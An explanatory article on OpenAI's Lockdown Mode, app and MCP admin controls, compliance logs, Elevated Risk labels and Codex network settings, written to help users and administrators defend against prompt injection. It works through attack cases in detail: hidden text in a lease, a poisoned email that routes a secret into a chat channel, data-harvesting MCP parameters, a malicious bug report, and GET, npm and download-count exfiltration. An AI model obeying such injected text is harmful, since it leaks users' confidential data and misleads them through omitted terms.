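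Lockdown Mode stops ChatGPT from downloading files for data analysis, but ChatGPT can still work on files that the user uploads. To have it analyze a table of population statistics, for example, the user has to find the file, save it and upload it, which takes a minute or two. This way, a person chooses which server to contact. However, uploading the file manually doesn't make its contents safer, since any hostile text in it still reaches ChatGPT.

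### What stays on

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect file uploads, image generation, memory or conversation sharing. It also doesn't change whether OpenAI may use a person's conversations to improve its models. In a managed workspace, administrators can configure many of these settings separately.

Lockdown Mode restricts what an attacker can extract through ChatGPT. It does not affect what OpenAI may do with a conversation or what the user chooses to publish, which may surprise people who turn it on for secrecy. A user who has allowed OpenAI to train on chats continues to allow it until they change a separate setting under Data controls. If a user shares a conversation that contains a draft contract, the recipient can read the contract.

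File uploads and memory matter more for security because both can bring hostile text into a conversation. OpenAI fixed the memory flaws behind ZombieAgent. But a similar flaw could let hostile text enter memory during a chat with Lockdown Mode on, then cause data theft in a later chat with it off.

The biggest exemption is Codex. OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access. Developers control that access on a separate screen, where they can list the domains Codex may contact and the types of request it may make. For example, they could limit it to reading a single documentation site.

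A software engineer could easily miss that Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict Codex's internet access. With Lockdown Mode on, hostile text on a web page that ChatGPT reads in an ordinary chat can't make it send data to a live page. If Codex reads the same text in a code repository and has unrestricted internet access, it can still send data out. Engineers who need strict limits therefore have to set them separately for ChatGPT and Codex.

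### ChatGPT Work and Developer Mode

OpenAI's list of restrictions was the same in early December 2026 as at the end of October. It still includes Agent Mode, which no longer exists, but does not name ChatGPT Work. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work on 9 July, five weeks after Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts.

The omission matters because Work has most of the abilities that Lockdown Mode removes from an ordinary chat. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) found that code in the version that runs in OpenAI's cloud could use the internet, apparently with every domain allowed by default, while code in an ordinary chat could not. Work can also control a full Chrome browser and publish websites. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it can fill in forms, use signed-in accounts and keep working after the user closes the computer. The desktop app adds another way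 to reach the live web, a built-in browser for both Work and Codex that OpenAI describes in *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

It is unclear whether Lockdown Mode covers Work. OpenAI may apply the Agent Mode restriction to Work, which replaced Agent Mode, and it describes Lockdown Mode as limiting tools across its products. But Work has a lot in common with Codex, which is exempt. The two share a usage allowance, according to *ChatGPT Work*, Chico State's guide for students and staff. The version of Work that runs on the user's own computer feels to Willison like Codex made less intimidating for people who don't write software.

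For anyone with sensitive data, it is safer to assume that Lockdown Mode does not cover Work until there is clear evidence that it does. A simple test is to turn Lockdown Mode on and ask Work to open a page that displays the current time, with nothing private in the chat. If Work reads the correct time from the page, it has live access. A failure would be weaker evidence that live access is blocked, since the code and the browser could be subject to different rules.

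The issue also affects free users. OpenAI offers the cloud browser only on paid plans other than the cheap Go plan, but its *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* lists Work in the desktop app on every plan, including Free.

Work does have its own restrictions. By default, the cloud browser asks the user before it visits a new website. Users can relax this by letting ChatGPT review addresses, or by allowing every site, which OpenAI advises against. They can also block individual sites, and Willison found a separate list of allowed domains for code. The default is a sensible precaution, but a busy user may approve a site that the attacker can read. Chico State is stricter and forbids using Work with certain classes of institutional data.

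OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* explains that Developer Mode gives ChatGPT full access to tools that developers connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to outside services. Some of these tools can change data as well as read it, and OpenAI calls the feature "powerful but dangerous".

On a personal account, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to external services, and app actions that change data, when they conflict with its protections. Developer Mode is designed to allow both. Lockdown Mode presumably takes priority, since users could otherwise easily bypass it by accident, but OpenAI's list of restrictions does not mention Developer Mode. Developers can avoid relying on this assumption by turning Developer Mode off before working with private data.

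### A contract with hidden instructions

Suppose Maria Lopez wants to rent a kitchen for her catering business. She tells ChatGPT that she can pay at most £2,400 a month, uploads the 30-page lease the landlord sent her, and asks for a summary of anything she should worry about.

The landlord has hidden two instructions in white text on page 19. The first directs ChatGPT to compare the tenant's budget with local rents by opening the page that matches the budget on a property website. The site has 30 of these pages, for rents from £1,500 to £2,950 in steps of £50. The second describes clause 14, which makes the tenant pay for structural repairs, as a standard term that the summary should leave out.

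With Lockdown Mode off, the model's training may well lead it to ignore both instructions. If it follows them, ChatGPT opens the page for £2,400. Safe Url allows the request because all 30 pages are in OpenAI's public index. The landlord owns the property website, so they can see in the server's log which page ChatGPT opened. A single fetch from 30 pages can reveal up to 4.9 bits, which is enough in this negotiation to tell the landlord how much rent to hold out for.

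With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT still reads the lease, including page 19, and may still follow the instructions. But it looks for the £2,400 page in the cache, where it finds either a stored copy or nothing, so the landlord's server logs no visit. An instruction to display an image from that server should also fail, so neither route should reveal Maria's budget.

The summary is equally bad in both cases. It leaves out clause 14, so Maria may sign the lease and later have to pay for a new roof. That could easily cost her more than the landlord would have gained by knowing her budget. Lockdown Mode can't prevent this because the omission requires no outbound request.

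Maria could also reveal the secret herself. If she asks ChatGPT to draft a reply to the landlord, the hidden text could lead it to mention her £2,400 limit, and she might send the draft from her own email account without reading it closely. A link in ChatGPT's answer could also reveal the limit. OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't include ordinary links, and if Maria clicked one, her own browser would make the request.

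Asking ChatGPT to check its summary may not help, because it would be reading the same hidden text. Maria could copy the lease into a plain text editor, which will often make white text visible. She should also read the clauses on rent and repairs herself before signing.

### Turning the mode on, and off for one chat

On an eligible personal or self-serve Business account, the user signs in and does the following:

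1. Open Settings and select Security.
2. Under Advanced security, turn on Lockdown Mode.
3. Select "Turn on" in the confirmation window.

On the web, a LOCKDOWN MODE label then appears in the composer, the box where the user types messages. Selecting the label shows the option "Turn off for this chat". The user can also choose "Disabled", and later "Enabled", under "Lockdown" in the chat's menu (•••). Either method changes only the current chat.

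The one-chat exception is useful because someone who needed a live train time would otherwise have to turn Lockdown Mode off for the whole account, and might forget to turn it back on.

But the exception applies to everything already in the chat. Suppose Maria reads the summary of her lease, then turns the mode off in the same chat to look up current rents. The lease is still part of the conversation, including the hidden text on page 19. ChatGPT may act on that text when it answers her next question, and the request for the £2,400 page can then reach the landlord's server. She still has the default protections, but Safe Url would allow this request. Turning the mode back on would stop further requests but wouldn't undo that one.

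An attacker could even try to get the user to turn Lockdown Mode off. The hidden text could have ChatGPT tell Maria that it couldn't check local rents because Lockdown Mode was on, and suggest turning it off for this chat. The suggestion would be convincing because the explanation could well be true. Although the restrictions don't depend on the model's judgement, the user decides whether to lift them, and may base that decision on an answer the attacker has influenced.

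Maria would be safer leaving the mode on in the chat with the lease and looking up rents in a new chat with the mode off. The new chat doesn't contain the lease, and she doesn't need to mention her budget in it. But ChatGPT may have saved her budget to memory during the first chat, and could then use it in the new one. She should check what ChatGPT has remembered, or turn memory off, before she opens the new chat.

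## Connected apps and administrator roles under Lockdown Mode

Maria Lopez uploaded her lease to ChatGPT. If she had connected her email, ChatGPT could also have accessed everything in her inbox. Under Lockdown Mode, OpenAI decides what connected apps can still do on a personal account, while in a managed workspace an administrator decides and can allow access that the mode would otherwise block.

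### Personal accounts and managed workspaces

Apps can offer read actions, which fetch data (for example, by searching a mailbox), and write actions, which change something in the outside service (for example, by sending a message). OpenAI says that on personal and self-serve Business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and write actions only "when those actions conflict with its security protections". Finances in ChatGPT and the shopping agents don't work at all while the mode is on.

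The rule was simpler in June, when Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode blocked live connector access and connector write actions, with no conditions. OpenAI doesn't list the actions that conflict with the mode's protections, so users can't tell in advance whether an app will keep working. Anyone who wants to be sure can disconnect the app's account in Settings. Changing its permissions is not enough, because that leaves the connection in place.

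In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available under Lockdown Mode. OpenAI explains that the mode doesn't automatically disable every app because some critical workflows rely on them. This is a reasonable compromise, since a law firm that couldn't search its own files through ChatGPT might never turn the mode on. But the protection then depends partly on the administrator's judgement, because ordinary software enforces the administrator's rules even when they are wrong.

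Some defaults make mistakes easy. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with some apps already enabled. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that when an administrator allows both read and write actions for an app, ChatGPT also selects a setting that enables any new actions automatically. A chat app that could only set reminders when it was reviewed might later be able to post messages. Administrators can prevent this by choosing "Disable new actions", which doesn't affect existing actions.

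### Creating a Lockdown Mode role

Members of a managed workspace get Lockdown Mode through a role, which is a named set of permissions. OpenAI's help article on the mode describes this as a job for workspace admins. The more detailed OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* allows only workspace owners to create and assign roles, so an admin who can't find the button may need to ask an owner. The owner does the following:

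1. Open Workspace settings, then Permissions & roles, then Custom roles.
2. Select Create role, enter a name and description, and save.
3. Designate it as a Lockdown Mode role, and review which apps and actions it allows.
4. Open Role assignments, select + Add, choose one or more groups, and select Done.

Where the workspace supports it, an owner can also assign the role directly to one person. Changes can take up to five minutes.

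Members often have several roles, and with ordinary roles they get every permission that at least one role grants. If one role turns web search off and another turns it on, the member can search the web. This works well for everyday permissions because members who join a project gain new tools without losing the ones they had.

ChatGPT evaluates Lockdown Mode separately from ordinary roles, so its restrictions apply even when an ordinary role grants a capability that Lockdown Mode blocks. Otherwise, a lawyer under Lockdown Mode who also belonged to a group testing live web search would get live search back. To lift the restrictions, an owner has to remove the person or their group from the Lockdown Mode role.

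A member can also lose Lockdown Mode's protection by accident. When someone leaves what OpenAI calls a dynamic group, they lose any role they had through it. Losing an ordinary role usually removes access to something, but losing a Lockdown Mode role restores access, and the member may not notice. Assigning the role directly seems safer for the few people most at risk.

Whatever their role, members can only use an app to see what they could already open in the outside service. An attacker who steals data through the app is therefore limited to what the victim can see, though a senior partner can see a great deal.

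### Why reading and writing carry different risks

When ChatGPT searches a mailbox, it sends the search terms to the email provider and gets messages back. An attacker elsewhere doesn't see this exchange, even if the search terms came from hostile text. So a read action can give ChatGPT the data an attacker wants to steal, but it doesn't normally send that data to the attacker. It can also bring hostile text into the conversation.

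A write action produces something, such as a message, a shared file or a new comment. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI considers writes inherently riskier because they create an observable side effect. An attacker who can see the result can read any stolen data it contains. In terms of the lethal trifecta, reading email provides the private data and the untrusted content, and a visible write provides a way to send the data to the attacker.

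When an attacker runs an app, even an action that only reads from it can send the attacker data. This is a particular concern with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which a program called an MCP server offers tools to an AI system. To use a tool, ChatGPT fills in its parameters, like the blanks on a form, and sends them to the server, which returns a result. Organisations can build their own servers or connect to other people's, and OpenAI doesn't verify these custom servers.

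OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* gives the example of a flight-booking server with a tool for looking up schedules. The tool has parameters for a summary of the conversation, the user's annual income and their home address. Looking up a flight is a read action, but if ChatGPT fills in those parameters, the server's operator receives the information. This leak doesn't require hidden instructions. A server can also label a write action as a read action, so an administrator who allows only reads is relying on the developer to label actions honestly.

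An app can be unsafe even if its developer is honest, because an attacker can use it both to send ChatGPT hostile instructions and to receive private data. For example, if a company connects ChatGPT to its customer support system, an attacker can open a support ticket with instructions that could trick ChatGPT into putting private data in the reply.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI asks administrators to consider the risk of each app and action before allowing it under Lockdown Mode, and does not rate any of them as low risk.

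| What the administrator would allow | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High | The operator may misuse whatever ChatGPT sends |
| Writing through a trusted app when outsiders can see the result, or might be able to | High | An attacker may be among the people who see it |
| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium | The write still has a side effect, so it is riskier than reading |
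| Reading through a trusted app | Medium | It can supply sensitive data, but it has no side effect |
| Searching an index that administrators manage | Medium | It can expose sensitive data, but may avoid a live request to the provider |

OpenAI advises against both high-risk categories for people in Lockdown Mode. Under its rule for write actions, administrators should leave a write action off unless they can confirm that a malicious actor can't see its result. Believing that nobody outside the company reads a channel is not enough.

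Indexed sources work somewhat like the web cache. ChatGPT searches a copy of the organisation's files that OpenAI made earlier, so the search itself needn't contact the provider. This category may be obsolete, though. OpenAI's guide to admin controls states that administrator-managed sync, which built these indexes, is no longer available, but the article on Lockdown Mode still lists indexed sources. Administrators should check whether their workspace has any before planning around them.

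A write action that is too risky to allow in general may be acceptable under a narrower rule. The whitepaper describes Parameter Constraints, which let Enterprise administrators limit the values ChatGPT can enter when it uses a tool. For example, they can restrict email recipients to addresses at the company's own domain. ChatGPT could still write an email to an attacker, but the software would block it from being sent. Constraints can also keep out some hostile text, for instance by limiting ChatGPT's searches to messages from approved senders. These controls are deterministic, so they fit well with the rest of Lockdown Mode.

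Administrators could easily confuse this with the Manage domains setting. According to OpenAI's current guide, that setting controls which email domains people's accounts must belong to when they connect an app. It doesn't control whom those accounts can write to. If its list is empty, every domain is allowed.

Confirmation requests are a weaker safeguard. The June whitepaper says every external write action requires confirmation, but OpenAI's newer *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says this depends on the settings. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything. With "Allow low-risk actions", it approves some actions itself. OpenAI gives sending a message as an example of an action that may need additional review. For people in Lockdown Mode, "Allow read actions" seems the loosest sensible choice, since ChatGPT still asks before making changes. Workspace Agents,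 which members can build for recurring jobs, have their own approval settings, so administrators have to check those separately.

### A legal team's three requests

Suppose a law firm puts the team negotiating a settlement under Lockdown Mode. The client is willing to pay up to £3 million, and several emails mention the figure. The team asks the administrator to allow three things.

- **Reading email in Outlook.** According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar app for ChatGPT*, the app can search and reference messages. The firm trusts Outlook and ChatGPT would only be reading, so this is medium risk.
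- **Posting updates to a chat channel that includes outside guests.** The firm trusts the chat service too, but an expert witness and two of the client's accountants can read the channel. The administrator can't confirm that nobody hostile has access to a guest's account, so this is high risk.
- **Using an MCP server that looks up court decisions.** One of the lawyers found it online, and nobody at the firm knows who runs it. This is high risk even if the server only offers read actions.

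The danger depends on which requests the administrator grants together.

| What the administrator allows | Where the £3 million figure could go |
|---|---|
| Email only | Nowhere through the app, though hostile text could still spoil a summary |
| Email and the chat channel | To anyone who can read the channel |
| Email and the MCP server | To whoever runs the server |
| The MCP server only | To whoever runs the server, if the figure is already in the conversation |

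An attacker could use email and the chat channel together to obtain confidential information. In this example, someone working for the other side has gained access to a guest's account in the channel and sends one of the lawyers an email that looks like a routine scheduling note. Hidden text in the email asks for the next channel update to include the client's agreed ceiling "for the record". When the lawyer asks ChatGPT to go through the day's messages and post an update, ChatGPT finds the figure in an email from the client and includes it. Lockdown Mode has blocked live browsing, web images and Deep Research, but the attacker doesn't need any of them because the figure is now in the channel, where the guest's account can read it.

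ChatGPT might post to Slack without the lawyer asking it to. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can use the Slack app automatically when it is relevant, without the user selecting it, and hostile text could try to make the app seem relevant. ChatGPT might still ask for confirmation. An attentive lawyer would then notice the £3 million, but a busy one might approve an update that was otherwise exactly what they wanted.

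Combining email with the MCP server creates a different way for data to leak. An attacker who operates the server doesn't need a hostile email. The server's search tool can include a parameter for the facts of the case, and ChatGPT may fill it in at length because more detail should produce better results. If the operator has no connection to the other side, a hostile email could still lead ChatGPT to send the figure to the server. The email's author wouldn't receive it, but the firm would have disclosed a client's secret to a stranger.

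The administrator can reasonably allow email and refuse the other two requests as they stand. The lawyers can read the updates and post them themselves. If they need ChatGPT to post, the administrator could try to limit it to an internal channel, perhaps with a Parameter Constraint on the channel's name.

In that case, the administrator should also check the chat app's other write actions. In Slack, these can include inviting people to conversations, which would let ChatGPT add an outsider to an internal channel, and updating the user's profile, where even a short status line could contain "3 million". The Slack app in ChatGPT is a separate product from @ChatGPT, an assistant that people use inside Slack. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, @ChatGPT doesn't respond to guests, but this doesn't stop guests from seeing the Slack app's posts.

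The administrator should vet the MCP server. OpenAI recommends servers hosted by the service's own provider, such as Stripe's server for Stripe, over unofficial ones run by third parties. The administrator should also read every parameter and ask why a search for court decisions needs it.

According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of an approved server's list of tools and their inputs, so the developer can't add a parameter for the client's name without an administrator reviewing the change. But the copy doesn't restrict what the server does with the data. An operator who deleted every query in March could start keeping them in April without changing the list of tools.

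In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, members with the right permission can connect a custom server privately for testing before an administrator publishes it to everyone. The legal team shouldn't have that permission. The server can also be connected through Codex in the command line or a code editor, where ChatGPT's controls on custom servers don't directly apply, according to the whitepaper.

### What the compliance logs record

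OpenAI's Compliance Platform gives organisations records of what happens in their workspace, which they can export to their own security software. It is separate from Lockdown Mode, and turning the mode on doesn't change which records are available.

According to the whitepaper, each entry in the app records includes the time, the user, the app and usually the conversation. Separate entries record what ChatGPT sent and what the app returned. In OpenAI's sample, a user has ChatGPT search Google Drive for recent architecture decisions, and the app's response lists the titles and addresses of two documents.

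If the legal team's ChatGPT sent the £3 million figure to the MCP server, the request entry should contain it. The firm could find out what it had disclosed, to which server and in which conversation. It could then warn the client, disconnect the server and search for similar requests from other lawyers.

None of this would get the figure back. ChatGPT sends requests without waiting for someone to read the log. OpenAI aims to have 99% of entries in a log file within 30 minutes, but the server may have the figure within seconds. Even an alert that worked perfectly would arrive too late to stop the first request, though it might interrupt a longer theft.

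The coverage also has gaps. OpenAI tells administrators to confirm which records each app supports before relying on them. It also limits the platform to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so a hospital on the Healthcare plan could have Lockdown Mode roles without these logs.

An organisation has to set up log exports before anything goes wrong, because OpenAI keeps each log file for only 30 days and the platform can't recreate records from before the organisation started using it. Suppose a firm is negotiating for a client and the other side seems to know the client's limit. If the firm waits six weeks to investigate, the log entry that would explain it will be gone unless the firm saved its own copy.

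## What an Elevated Risk label tells users and what it does not do

An Elevated Risk label marks a feature that introduces some risks the industry's safety measures don't yet fully address, according to OpenAI's help article *Elevated Risk labels*. Prompt injection is the most common of these risks. OpenAI puts the label beside the feature, usually where the user turns it on, but the label doesn't prevent anyone from using the feature. It has a standard icon, an exclamation mark inside a shield, and usually comes with guidance or a "Learn more" link.

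The label applies to the feature as a whole, regardless of what the user is doing with it. Some early reports got this wrong. *OpenAI Adds Lockdown Mode & Risk Labels to ChatGPT* (2026) described labels that automatically flag suspicious prompts and answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) described a warning that appears when someone opens a link OpenAI can't verify, which fits Safe Url's warnings but not the labels. Someone who expects ChatGPT to label dangerous text may assume that an unlabelled answer is safe, but ChatGPT can summarise a hostile email without showing a label.

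### Which features carry the label

OpenAI introduced the labels for "a short list of existing capabilities" but didn't publish the list, and the help article doesn't include one either. The only example OpenAI named in February was network access for Codex. For the rest, users have to look through the documentation of individual features. As of early December 2026, that documentation marks at least these:

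| Product | Feature | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Developer Mode | Reading and writing through any tool on a connected MCP server |
| ChatGPT | "Allow all actions" for an app | Supported actions without further approval requests |
| Codex | Network access | Contacting outside servers during a task |
| Codex | "Dangerous full access" | Running commands with no sandbox and no approval requests |
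| Codex Chrome extension | "Always allow browser content" | Using websites without asking first |
| Codex Chrome extension | Browser history | Using past browsing as material for a task |

Two of the Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the other two from its *Codex Chrome extension*. OpenAI describes the app setting without the icon, but writes that it "carries elevated risk" and refers readers to the help article.

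The Chrome labels were probably added after February. In *Codex for Chrome*, a guide dated 7 May, Vaughan (2026) reports that the "Always allow browser content" setting has the label, and calls the setting almost certainly the wrong choice for enterprise users. When it is on, Codex can visit any site in the user's signed-in browser without asking. Codex still has to ask each time it uses browser history, which has no permanent permission.

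OpenAI's announcement didn't name the labelled features in Atlas. This omission is now mostly of historical interest because, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent features to ChatGPT and Codex. Neither the announcement nor the help article mentions removing a label from a feature that is still in use.

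Users can now add a custom MCP server from the Plugins menu without turning on Developer Mode or seeing its Elevated Risk label. For each server, they have to read a risk warning and tick "I understand and want to continue." This seems better than a single label on Developer Mode, since some servers are much riskier than others. But OpenAI's instructions don't call this warning an Elevated Risk label, so anyone looking only for the label would miss it.

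A missing Elevated Risk label is weak evidence that a feature is safe, because some powerful features have no label. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains how Codex can click and type in other programs on a Mac, including a browser where the user is signed in. The page warns that websites can contain malicious content and recommends staying present for sensitive tasks, but it has no Elevated Risk label.

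The label also has only one level. Letting Codex look through browser history once carries the same label as letting it run any command with no sandbox, though the second could do far more damage. By contrast, OpenAI's *Codex Manual* has four levels for telling developers how finished a feature is, from "Under development" to "Stable", with advice for each.

### The Codex internet access screen

OpenAI's main example of a label is on the screen that controls internet access for Codex in the cloud. The screen already had a detailed warning when *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) described it on 3 June 2025, the day OpenAI introduced the feature. The February change gave that warning a standard name and icon.

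A cloud task has two phases. First, setup scripts install the software the project needs, with full internet access. Then the agent starts work, by default with no internet access. The screen controls internet access in the second phase. Developers configure it separately for each environment, which is the saved setup in which Codex runs a project's tasks. Lockdown Mode does not change these settings.

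Suppose a developer maintains the ordering website for Maria Lopez's catering business and asks Codex to fix a bug that a stranger has reported. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of such a report, which includes instructions to run a short command, supposedly to reproduce an error. The command sends the latest commit (the most recent set of saved changes to the code) to an outside server. OpenAI describes this as a leak of the commit message, but the command would normally send the changed code as well.

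If the switch is off, the command can't reach the server, but Codex also can't look up documentation or download a missing package while it works. The setup phase still has internet access, so a malicious package installed during setup could contact its author. Any passwords or keys the developer has configured for the environment are also available during setup. OpenAI removes them before the agent starts, which at least keeps them away from a hostile bug report.

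If the switch is on, the developer chooses which domains Codex may contact. "None" starts with an empty list, and the developer adds domains one by one. "Common dependencies" allows about 70 domains that programmers routinely download software from, and the developer can add more. "All" allows every domain.

The last setting limits which HTTP methods, or types of request, Codex can use. A program normally uses GET to fetch a page and POST to submit something. The developer can restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for reading. *Securing Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the domain list controls where the agent can connect, and the method filter controls what it can do once connected.

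That distinction is useful, but a GET request can still carry data out. Loading the soup address that contained Maria's name and street would be an ordinary GET request. The filter stops Codex from submitting the commit in the body of a POST request, but an attacker could have Codex put the code in a web address instead. The limited length of an address is only a small obstacle, because a script can make many requests quickly.

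The table shows what would happen to OpenAI's example under different settings, assuming that Codex follows the instructions in the bug report.

| Domains allowed | Methods allowed | The command in the bug report | What an attacker could try instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Works | Nothing else is necessary |
| All | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Fails | Putting the code in addresses on the attacker's own server |
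| Common dependencies | All | Fails, because its server isn't on the list | Uploading the code to a site that is on the list |
| Common dependencies | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Fails | Leaking small amounts through the choice of public pages or packages |
| One documentation site | GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | Fails | Very little, unless the attacker can see that site's traffic |

The risk in the third row is realistic. Willison pointed out that any site in the preset might offer a way to send data out. The security company PromptArmor gives the example of npm, a JavaScript package-sharing site in the preset. Anyone with a free account can publish there, so a prompt injection could make the agent publish private data in a package the attacker can read. The method filter should block this because publishing is an upload. The two settings therefore work much better together than either does alone.

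For the fourth row, an attacker could publish several obscure packages, each standing for a different answer, and use public download counts to see which one Codex fetched. This would be slow and unreliable, but could be enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

None of these settings makes incoming material safe, because an allowed site can still supply a package with a security hole or a page with hostile instructions. The on-screen warning lists malware, vulnerabilities and code with licence restrictions, as well as prompt injection and theft. It recommends allowing only the necessary domains and methods, and reviewing Codex's output and work log. Limiting access is more valuable than reviewing, since a developer who finds a leak in the log is too late to stop it.

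Codex has separate settings when it runs on a developer's own computer. Network access is off by default there too, but if the developer turns it on without also turning on a feature called `network_proxy`, commands can contact any server. A developer used to the cloud screen might expect the network access setting to include a domain list.

OpenAI describes using a stricter policy than "All" when it runs Codex internally. The policy doesn't allow open-ended outbound access, and unfamiliar domains need approval. This is a sensible model for other companies, and they can implement part of it with the domain list on the cloud screen.

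### When OpenAI will remove a label

In February OpenAI wrote that it "will remove" the label from a feature once security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The wording in the help article is now weaker: OpenAI "may remove" the label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated for users". Neither text gives a test, a threshold or a date. OpenAI decides whether a feature has met the standard, and outsiders have no way to check that decision.

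OpenAI doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025), so it must either keep the labels forever or remove them when it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Removing them at that point is reasonable, since people accept some risk from email and web browsers. But users would need to know what level of risk OpenAI had accepted.

OpenAI could commit to removing a label when the success rate of attacks on that feature stays below a stated figure, including attacks by outsiders who have had time to adapt. It already has numbers it could use, such as the success rates of its automated attacker, GPT-Red. The rule would be flawed because test results depend heavily on who is attacking, but it would be more informative than "reasonably mitigated".

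OpenAI's description of the label applies it to features and doesn't tie it to a model, so a developer would see the same label with GPT-6 Sol as with GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-Red succeeded far more often against Sol.

### What the warranty note means for a customer

According to the help article, OpenAI offers labelled features "on an optional and early access basis", outside the "standard representations and warranties" for its generally available services. This matters mainly to businesses. Representations and warranties are statements and promises in a contract, for example that a service will work as its documentation describes. If one is false, the customer may have a claim against the supplier.

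The words "early access" seem to place the labelled features under the Beta Services section of OpenAI's *Service Terms*, which covers features offered on an alpha, preview, early access or beta basis. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the section's 2026 wording, in which OpenAI does not warrant that Beta Services will be free of errors, or that content will be "secure or not lost or damaged".

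Suppose the developer of Maria's website works for an agency with a business contract and turns on internet access, and a malicious bug report then causes a client's code to leak. The agency would struggle to argue that OpenAI had broken a promise about the feature's security, because OpenAI had excluded that feature from its security promises. The note may not settle other questions, such as the parties' duties under data-protection law or a separately negotiated contract.

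The agency may also have less protection if the feature changes. Under a 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement, a customer can terminate after an update that materially reduces what the services can do, unless the update affects beta features. A company that relies on a labelled feature may want to plan for losing it.

The note probably changes little for personal accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Warranties*, the ordinary terms of use already provide the service "as is", and OpenAI disclaims warranties as far as the law allows. It adds that such disclaimers may be partly ineffective in EU consumer contracts.

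OpenAI treats Codex's internet access as early access, which is odd because the feature had been available for eight months before it was labelled. The label is partly a legal notice, and a developer who reads only the security warning could easily miss that. Before enabling a labelled feature for staff, a company should have whoever handles its contracts read the note. If the company needs a promise about security, it should ask OpenAI for one in writing.

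### Whether a label leads to an informed choice

OpenAI defends the labels by arguing that some people are comfortable with the risks and should be able to decide for themselves. This argument is most convincing for Codex. In the safety report for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that letting users choose internet access for each project was necessary for work that had previously been impossible. A developer testing public code in an environment without passwords risks little, and banning internet access would hinder that person a lot for almost no gain in safety.

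A consistent label should also help people who use several products. Someone who has learned what the shield icon means in Codex can recognise it in ChatGPT, without having to work out whether two differently worded warnings describe the same danger. The label appears near the switch, where users can still act on it.

To make an informed choice, the developer needs to know roughly how likely an attack is, what an attacker could take, and which settings would reduce the damage. The Codex screen covers the last two well. It lists the main risks, links to a worked example and puts the domain list directly below the switch. But it doesn't indicate how likely an attack is, and "Elevated" could mean one in ten or one in a million. OpenAI does publish success rates for attacks on its models elsewhere.

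OpenAI introduced Developer Mode in September 2025 with many warnings, but Willison wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that people tend to ignore such warnings. He was confident that most people experimenting with MCP didn't understand prompt injection. This is an expert's opinion, but OpenAI made a similar assumption when it designed Safe Url, expecting people to click through frequent warnings without thinking.

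People often stop reading a warning after seeing it many times without anything bad happening, which is usually called habituation. It is probably a bigger problem for approval requests than for the labels, because a developer might see the label on the internet access screen once per environment, whereas an agent could ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. But several of the labelled settings exist to remove approval requests, so someone tired of being asked has a good reason to turn on "Always allow browser content" and may not want to read about its risks.

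In July 2026, according to TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, Codex deleted some Mac users' home folders while trying to set up a temporary directory. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, said the problem occurred only on systems with full access turned on. No attacker was involved. The incident shows that people turn on full access on computers with files they care about, though it's unclear whether they had read the warning or whether a better one would have changed their minds.

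OpenAI also tries to reduce approval fatigue in Codex by letting developers send approval requests to a second AI agent, which spares them many interruptions. The agent checks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, and destructive actions. It denies requests that it rates as critical, and if the review itself fails, the action doesn't run. But the reviewer is also a model, so it doesn't give the kind of guarantee that a domain list does.

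A more basic objection is that warnings shift responsibility to users. University of Sydney (2025) said of Atlas, before the labels existed, that OpenAI was "quietly shifting the burden of safety onto unsuspecting consumers". Willison similarly complained that the browser's main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent at all times. The warranty note strengthens the objection because OpenAI tells customers to use labelled features only if they are comfortable with the risks, and withdraws its usual promises.

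The objection is less persuasive when a feature is off by default, because people who never touch the setting aren't exposed. Willison himself called OpenAI's approach to Codex sensible in June 2025, citing the default and the domain list. He was much harsher about Developer Mode. The two cases differ in how much ordinary software limits the damage after someone ignores the warning. A developer who skims the Codex warning and accepts "Common dependencies" with read-only methods is still fairly well protected, while one who skims the Developer Mode warning has to rely mainly on approval requests. OpenAI also lets users save their approval of a tool for the rest of a conversation.

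OpenAI's announcement and help article report no measurements of how the labels affect behaviour. Researchers have long studied browser warnings, but their findings may not apply here, because those warnings typically interrupt a visit to one suspicious site, while the labels appear beside a setting that someone has deliberately looked for. OpenAI could test the labels by showing them to a random half of the developers who open the internet access screen, then comparing how many in each half turned access on, how many domains they allowed, and whether they could name something an attacker might steal. If the only difference were that fewer people turned access on, the test would show that the label deterred people but not that it helped them make an informed choice.

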